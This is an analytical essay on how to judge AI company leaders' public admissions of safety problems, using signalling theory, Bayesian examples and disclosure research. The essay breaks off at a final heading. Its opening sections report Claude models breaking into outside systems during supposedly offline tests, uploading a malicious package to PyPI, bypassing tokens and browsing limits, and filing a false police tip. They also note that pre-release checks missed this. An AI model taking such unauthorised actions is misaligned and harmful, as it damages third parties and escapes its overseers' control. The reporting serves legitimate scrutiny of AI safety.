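# How to weigh AI executives' public admissions of unsolved safety problems

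## What executives have conceded and how to test a concession

Since 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have told legislators, interviewers and investors that AI may cause a catastrophe, and that nobody fully understands how the most advanced models work or has a proven way to control much stronger ones. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models and are usually called frontier AI companies. An admission here means a public statement in which such a company or its leader concedes a risk, a failure or a lack of knowledge about its own AI. Courts use the word more narrowly. Admissions differ greatly in what they are evidence of, so people are too hasty when they cite them as proof that the danger is real or that the industry is advertising.

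Two concessions from September 2026 show the difference. On 1 September Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a preview of the company's GPT-6 Astra model that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (quoted in *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Eight days later Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

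No event could prove Altman's sentence false. In its account, Anthropic names models, gives the number of test runs and describes what the models did, so an outsider with the records could check the account for errors.

### Five kinds of admission

The most general admissions concern how poorly developers understand their models. Developers set up a very large network of numbers, and an automatic training process adjusts those numbers until the output improves. Alex Mallen, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen that this is more like growing a thing than designing it. A developer can therefore have every number in the model and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain such answers from the model's internal workings, and Google DeepMind compares its interpretability tools to a microscope. The tools are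 still weak. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5 to learn whether the model had really mistaken the internet for a simulation, the results "weakly suggested" that its written statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

Altman's sentence fits here only loosely, because he conceded ignorance of AI's consequences for the world, which would stay uncertain even if researchers could read every part of a model. The same is true of his remark to the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025, "No one knows what happens next", which Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

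Other admissions concern the lack of a method for control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers mostly check it from the outside, by giving the model a task and watching what it does. That can only expose bad behaviour in situations the testers have thought of, and Anthropic admitted that it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It said that how to build tests that show representatively how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, wrote in the same month that this kind of auditing was "starting to get really hard".

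Some executives state a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. This estimate is usually called p(doom).

Some admissions concern specific failures, such as the four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or a fee that guarded some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects.

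Last, executives admit to pressure to race. Altman told Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was arguing for a slower pace, but Umoh observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposed depended on industry-wide coordination, not on Anthropic acting alone. This kind of admission is about companies and their incentives. It also serves as an excuse, because an executive who says that competition forces the pace has explained in advance why the company will not slow down.

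A single interview can contain several kinds of concession, so quoting one remark as the executive's position leaves out the others. In *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026), Altman said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. He also said that things had gone quite well so far and that he did not want to sound "too doomer".

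### Belief, truth and action

Arguments about admissions tend to confuse three questions: whether the speaker believes what he says, whether it is true, and whether the company will act on it. Any combination of answers is possible. An executive may sincerely fear something that will never happen, or may hype a danger he privately doubts and turn out to be right. He may also believe a true warning and do nothing about it.

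Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field). *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses the difference between the first two questions. They argue that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on how a machine smarter than people would behave, which one can learn only by studying the technology. They add that researchers with no company to promote were giving the same warnings years before these companies existed.

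This is logically right, but it helps less in practice than it might seem to. Most legislators, investors and voters cannot judge the technical arguments for themselves and have to rely partly on testimony, so the executives' motives matter to them. If Anyone Builds It grants that incentives can tell us a little about how far to trust the executives. But even if every executive's warning were pure salesmanship, that would not be evidence of safety, and the question would still be open.

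Admissions are harder to weigh when executives' actions seem to contradict them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all mentioned rather high probabilities of catastrophe, about 10–25%, yet run businesses that remain committed to developing AI. People often infer that the executives cannot mean it, because nobody would build something they thought had a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster.

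But that depends on what the builder thinks would happen otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive puts the risk at 25% if his company stays in the race and 28% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. Continuing is then the safer choice by his own estimate. But an executive who simply wanted to win would give the same explanation. That a company keeps building is therefore little evidence of sincerity or insincerity, and a listener needs to look at narrower choices, such as what the company does when safety conflicts with a launch date.

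### Six tests

The first thing to check is the speaker's access to the facts. Anthropic held records of the four break-ins that nobody else had. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered. A wider search covered about 481 million, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The company is the best source available on the break-ins, and was at first the only one. Altman has likewise seen unreleased models, so his remarks about their abilities draw on evidence outsiders lack. But no one has observed a superintelligence, and running an AI company gives nobody inside knowledge of how one would behave.

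Technical skill is not a perfect substitute for having studied AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This basic argument in the safety literature holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that many AI experts have not studied this risk.

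A precise statement is worth more than a vague one because it can be publicly shown to be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic took this back. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw, and found that clearer signs of a real network did not meaningfully change its behavior and that it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

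One way to test a concession is to consider whether making it hurts the speaker's interests. Altman gave his warnings about "sobering" models in the days before OpenAI released one, and in the same conversation he promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon. A warning timed like that also advertises the product, which makes the charge of marketing plausible. A company that reports its own model attacking real firms gives regulators and plaintiffs material to use against it. But the company can also benefit from such candour. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and in its September account it also reassured readers by saying that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards on its released products would have added protection.

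Comparing public admissions with private statements would be a strong test, but private statements are hard to get and mostly come out through lawsuits, leaks and former employees. A rougher substitute is to compare what one person tells different audiences. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* pointed out that four days after the "sobering" interview, Altman was promoting Astra as a source of "genius-level employees" for small businesses. The two messages are compatible, since a powerful tool can be both useful and dangerous. If Anyone Builds It gives an earlier example. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In Congress in 2023, by the campaigners' account, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but did not mention that threat. Both statements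 are public, so they show at most a change of emphasis between audiences. They also count against the theory that executives exaggerate the danger to every audience.

Outside confirmation is easiest for specific failures. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. That confirms both the event and the lack of harm to an investigation. But while the police could verify this case, they had no means of knowing how many others there were.

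Outside investigators provide stronger evidence when they can choose what to examine. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, who were permitted to share confidential information. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, went further and ran its own test. It caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

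The last test is follow-through, meaning later conduct that fits what the admission implied or promised. It takes time to observe, and the standard has to be set beforehand, or almost any activity will pass. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by giving some models to selected partners first and by slowing or pausing some training and releases, "but neither is stopping". Whether that counts as follow-through depends on what they had said. It looks inadequate as a response to a claim that the technology might kill everyone, but it is a fair start on Altman's prediction that safety work would set OpenAI's pace, and anyone can keep checking whether launches are delayed when the safety work is late. A call for rules that would bind everybody is weaker evidence of follow-through. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published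 on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Applied to the two statements from September, the tests give very different results.

| Test | Altman: no one fully understands the consequences | Anthropic: four break-ins by Claude |
|---|---|---|
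| Access to the facts | Good on OpenAI's models, ordinary on the future of society | Very good; the company holds the transcripts |
| Precision | Low; nothing could refute it | High; named models, seven test runs, a described sequence of actions |
| Cost to the speaker | Low; part of a product preview | Real, though offset by credit for openness |
| Agreement with private statements | Unknown | Unknown, but METR may question staff |
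| Outside confirmation | Impossible as worded | Possible through METR and the organisations Claude attacked |
| Follow-through | Nothing promised | New tests and monitoring; newer models still did serious harm in about 30% of simulated re-runs, against 80% for Mythos 5 |

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have worked out in some detail how to judge a statement by what the speaker stands to lose by making it. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, in which an informed speaker sends messages to a listener who has to act, and faces no direct penalty for sending them, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still inform the listener, and how much it does depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

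In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to respond with exactly that number, while the speaker always wants a somewhat higher response. Here the number could be the level of danger, with the speaker wanting a response 0.1 above it. He cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the listener would expect him to inflate it. The most he can credibly convey is whether the danger is below or above 0.3. A listener who hears "low" responds with the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" responds with 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the speaker would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no preference. If it is lower he prefers to say "low", and if it is higher he prefers to say "high", so he has no reason to lie. If he wants a response 0.25 or more above the truth,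 nothing he says carries any information, and a sensible listener ignores him.

It is hard to tell whether AI executives overstate or understate the risks they see, so a listener cannot easily correct for the bias. Investors may reward them for describing their systems as enormously powerful, while talk of danger may drive customers away.

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) deals with the opposite case, in which the message takes substantial effort to send. Suppose that able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to those who finish a certain course and 1 to those who do not. The course takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in wages for a less able worker, but only 0.75 for an able one. Finishing it raises either worker's pay by 1, so only the able workers enrol. Employers can then identify them by their diplomas,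 even if the course taught them nothing.

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it is harder for someone who is faking. A possible example is the delay Amodei described on 30 November 2026, when he said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The main reasons he gave were the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the quality of its alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Losing six weeks is a serious setback in a race, and a company that saw no danger would gain little from it beyond a good reputation, so the delay is harder to fake than concern expressed in an interview. But an outsider would have to know that Anthropic could otherwise have started in November to be sure that the delay was a sacrifice, since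 the company would have given up nothing if it couldn't have started sooner.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference. All the numbers here are invented, and only the method carries over to real cases. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the executive warns of it". Then

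P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given not-D) × P(not-D)]

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. Suppose also that executives would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, since warnings bring attention in either case. A warning should raise the listener's belief to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. Now suppose an executive makes a sacrifice instead, which executives do with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. Starting again from 50%, the listener's belief should rise to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.025), or 89%. Even when the danger is real, the sacrifice is less common than the warning, but it is stronger evidence because it is eight times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, while the warning is only 4/3 times as likely.

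| Belief beforehand | After the cheap warning | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

A sceptic and a believer who hear the same interview should both keep roughly the views they started with. On these figures, silence would be stronger evidence than the warning. If the executive had said nothing, a listener who thought the danger was 50% likely to be real should have lowered that to 33%, because executives stay silent half as often when the danger is real as when it isn't.

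The 89% also assumes that the executive is in a position to know. A sacrifice is evidence of what the executive believes, and it is evidence of the truth only to the extent that the belief follows the facts. Suppose that executives who believe in the danger make the sacrifice 45% of the time and those who don't never do, so that the sacrifice proves sincerity. Suppose also that the executive would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.5 if it were not, because nobody can see far enough ahead to do better. The probability of the sacrifice is then 0.27 if the danger is real and 0.225 if it is not, so a listener who began at 50% should end at about 55%. A poorly informed executive's sincere sacrifice is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a well-informed executive's warning that involved no sacrifice. For this reason, the tests should include access to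 the facts, and a six-week delay is better evidence of what Amodei believes than of what superintelligence would do.

### Several executives are not several witnesses

If three executives give a warning that carries little risk for them, and each reached his view independently, the likelihood ratios multiply and a listener at 50% should move to 70%. If two of them are only repeating the third, the listener should stay at 57%, the level one warning justifies. Real cases lie between these two, probably closer to the second than one would guess from a list of famous names.

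Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before he led Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares say on If Anyone Builds It that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the founding and to Amodei before he joined, and warned all three about what they were planning. So the executives have heard some of the same arguments from the same people, and they face similar incentives. By September 2026 they were also coordinating their language. Axios reported that the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it. The letter is good evidence that the companies share a position, but it does little to show that they reached it through separate inquiries.

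Outsiders with nothing to sell have less reason to misstate the risk, but their estimates are not always independent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI, said in 2024 that his own impression put the risk above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. That is a reasonable way to form a view, but averaging his lower figure with his colleagues' estimates counts their opinions twice.

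Field found a similar pattern on a larger scale. The experts' answers clustered into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that may escape control, and the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read the literature. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right, but under either one, the answers within a cluster cannot each be counted as independent evidence.

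### What a p(doom) figure can and cannot tell

An engineer who gives a valve's failure rate has usually seen many valves fail, but no comparable record exists for AI and human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure is one person's judgement of factors such as how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment will be and how well governments will respond. Two people who agree on every known fact can therefore give figures that differ by a factor of ten, and no measurement can show which of them is wrong.

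The answers therefore vary enormously. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at effectively zero. Large surveys narrow the range, but they measure researchers' opinions and leave open whether researchers are any good at this sort of forecast. In the biggest survey, by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

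Much of the difficulty in comparing estimates of AI risk comes from differing definitions. In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave, among other figures, about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that most people would die as a result of building it. People commonly call both "p(doom)". Other people's figures cover the next decade or the next century, or apply only if someone builds superintelligence. Wording matters even without percentages. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

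The numbers still have some use. An executive who puts the risk at 25% has conceded that it isn't negligible, so it is reasonable to ask him why his company's plans look the way they do. But he has not reported a finding. If he says 10% one year and 25% the next, listeners can't tell new evidence from a change of mood unless he explains which event he means, over what period, and what he learned in between.

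## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that warnings are marketing

On 30 May 2023 the heads of three frontier AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller developers Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed, as did two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. The chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia did not. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the companies whose executives had signed and adds that Meta's leaders had not.

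More than 350 people had signed by the first day, many of them academics with no AI company to promote. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Hendrycks had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it.

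Because the statement was so short, signing it committed nobody to anything. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. No executive from the major AI companies backed that letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The executives may still have been sincere when they signed the later statement, since one can fear extinction and think a voluntary pause is bad policy. But signing required little or nothing of them, so an executive's signature should change a listener's view only slightly.

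### What each motive would lead one to expect

Critics explained such warnings in several ways. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them for their own benefit. He compared the campaign to that of social media companies such as Facebook, which asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that the "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

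People tend to run these accusations together, although evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. Each would leave different traces.

| Main motive | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Advertising the product's power | Warnings from whoever sells the most AI, especially near launches and funding rounds |
| Regulatory capture | Support for rules that weigh on smaller rivals, and resistance to rules that bind the speaker's own company |
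| Diverting attention from present harms | Warnings that grow when legislators take up those harms, and listeners who then worry about them less |
| Recruiting worried researchers | Messages written for researchers, and private talk about hiring |
| Protecting a reputation in advance | Early, general warnings that the company can point to after an accident |
| Sincere concern | The same view before there was anything to sell, and in private |

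An executive can have several of these motives at once, so the most that evidence can do is show which of them mattered.

### Who warned and who played it down

The companies that make the most money from AI have mostly played down fears about it, which would be surprising if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and his successor, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about astonishing benefits without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. Mark Zuckerberg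 of Facebook, now Meta, had called Elon Musk's fears "hysterical" by 2016, according to a reporter's message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' correspondence.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the whole technology industry invented the extinction story, but weaker evidence against a narrower version of the marketing charge. Microsoft can sell AI by promising to save office workers time, and a public scare might hurt its other products. A start-up with no profits has to persuade investors that it may build something unprecedented, and warning that its technology could end the world can help it do that.

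The narrower version predicts that a start-up will drop the subject once it has the money. Altman did talk less about extinction as OpenAI grew, and his essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) does not mention it. But a sincere man with new investors, lawyers and customers to reassure might also have gone quiet. By September 2026 he was giving warnings again. KTVU's *Live updates* on the Musk trial had put OpenAI's value at $852 billion that May, which suggests he no longer needed warnings to get investors' attention. However, a product launch was days away, so advertising could still have been a motive.

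The split could also reflect how these leaders came to their jobs. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful were more likely to found companies devoted to it, while Nadella and Jassy rose through companies that sold other things. The specialised companies' leaders would then be more worried than the rest even if marketing played no part.

Silence does not always mean that an executive sees no danger, either. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word implies that Musk was wrong to favour humans over machines. This is one litigant's account of a former friend, but if it is accurate, Page may have kept quiet because the danger bothered him less than it bothered Musk.

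The evidence on regulatory capture is also mixed. In the month of the statement, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful models. He also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome, as the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out in the magazine Undark. One would expect a company trying to capture its regulator to support regulation in general while threatening to leave over a specific set of rules. But one would expect the same from a company that is worried about AI and, like most companies, dislikes being regulated. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether OpenAI supported a strict rule that bound it more tightly than its rivals.

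### What the founders wrote before they had a product

Altman gave his 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and before OpenAI began in December. He argued in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that a machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to the way people kill bacteria when they wash their hands, without any ill will towards them. He added that programs often achieve their goals in unpredicted ways, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then assume the technology would never come.

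In June 2015 Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, records the remark, along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The remark was presumably half a joke, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory that Altman began warning of catastrophe only when he had a chatbot to sell.

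The private record from the same months is consistent with the public one. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to "stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and concluded that someone other than Google should develop it first. In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

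These emails are better evidence than an interview, but they don't prove what anyone believed. Musk was very rich and already known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his support. By November 2015 Musk was offering to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors did not. An email about the end of humanity was therefore also, in a sense, a funding pitch to the investor most likely to respond to it. The emails also reached the public through a bitter lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts, so each side had some control over what became public. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the private journal of Greg Brockman, the company's president. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

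The *OpenAI Email Archives* support the recruiting motive more than any other self-interested one. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that its whole point was "to attract top talent". In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the company would have to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but thought that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". So the founders chose their public words with hiring in mind. But the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the launch appealed to idealism more than fear. They promised public benefit and freedom from financial obligations, and did not mention danger.

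On 24 June 2015, Altman told Musk that he would hold back a letter on regulation until the new project was under way, then release it as something the project had made him think about. He timed and framed his warnings for effect, but this doesn't show that he disbelieved them, since he had published the same fears four months earlier.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The critics' strongest argument is about the warnings' effects, so it does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Cigarette companies responded to the evidence against their product by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, found a better trick by talking about enormous future harms so that the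 documented ones look small. European Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, and in early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. By Kayser-Bril's account, she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

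The speech is evidence that the statement reached the top of European politics, but the rest of the argument is weaker. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech, and it would have changed what politicians worried about even if no executive had spoken. Kayser-Bril attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out the nonprofit that published it and the academics at the top of its list of signatories. He doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept using it.

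*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) disputes the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Critics say that these warnings attract investment, let executives dominate policy debates, and turn the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. The paper examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about extinction. AI executives were prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives had also been prominent while playing down risks. Politicians also continued to act against current harms, for instance through Californian laws on deepfakes.

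This is a good reply to the claim that present harms dropped off the agenda. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they would otherwise have received more attention, because nobody can observe what California would have done without the statement. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of the researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter, so readers who trust the executives less because of their interests should also trust this argument a little less.

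Experiments can provide the missing comparison, at least for ordinary people's opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

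Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The one result that favours the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

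The participants in the experiments were not legislators, and reading headlines for a few minutes is a poor model of years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, draws roughly the right conclusion. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' time.

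Extinction warnings may not be a very effective way to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a company that wanted to distract voters from those subjects by frightening them chose a weak method, though it may have worked better on politicians.

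### Whether confession buys trust

The reputation motive depends on people judging a speaker more kindly for volunteering bad news. Trial lawyers call this tactic stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it with simulated juries. In one study, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial, in which a damaging fact about the defendant was left out, revealed by the prosecutor, or disclosed by the defence lawyer before the prosecutor raised it. A second study, with 148 students, used a negligence case in which the key witness volunteered the damaging fact himself. In both studies, volunteering the fact significantly reduced the harm it did, apparently by making that side more credible. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, later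 found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the speaker did nothing to play the fact down.

Students in both damaging versions of the assault trial learned the same fact, so their verdicts differed because of who mentioned it first. That is a reason to be careful with a company's account of its own failures. Readers of Anthropic's report on the four break-ins could ask what they would have thought if one of the victims had published the same details. The comparison fits the 2023 extinction statement less well, because a defence lawyer's admission concerns something that has already happened, and the statement revealed no misconduct by anybody.

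An admission can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. They paid 147 students to guess the value of coins in six jars. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. "Advisors" examined each jar closely and sent the estimator a suggestion. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group estimators could read this in a note under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the average results.

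| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

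Advisors whose conflict of interest was disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much, relative to their own estimates, as those whose conflict was hidden. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average guess looks accurate only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Cain suggests that some advisors exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt the disclosure had given them permission to exaggerate.

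This result calls for caution because the differences in pay between the two conflict groups fall just short of statistical significance, and because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value. A follow-up with 261 people and real house prices dealt with the second problem. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers' suggestions averaged roughly $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators again earned less when they were told of the conflict.

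An AI executive who says "we are in a race, and this is dangerous" is somewhat like the advisor with the note. He may feel freer to carry on because everyone has heard the warning, and his listeners may overestimate how well they have allowed for his interests. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but the research suggests a remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice more or less at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. The second opinion worked well only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the bias was obvious and the two pieces of advice arrived together. An executive's estimate of the risk is therefore best read alongside one from somebody with no financial stake in the outcome.

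### How a sincere speaker can profit

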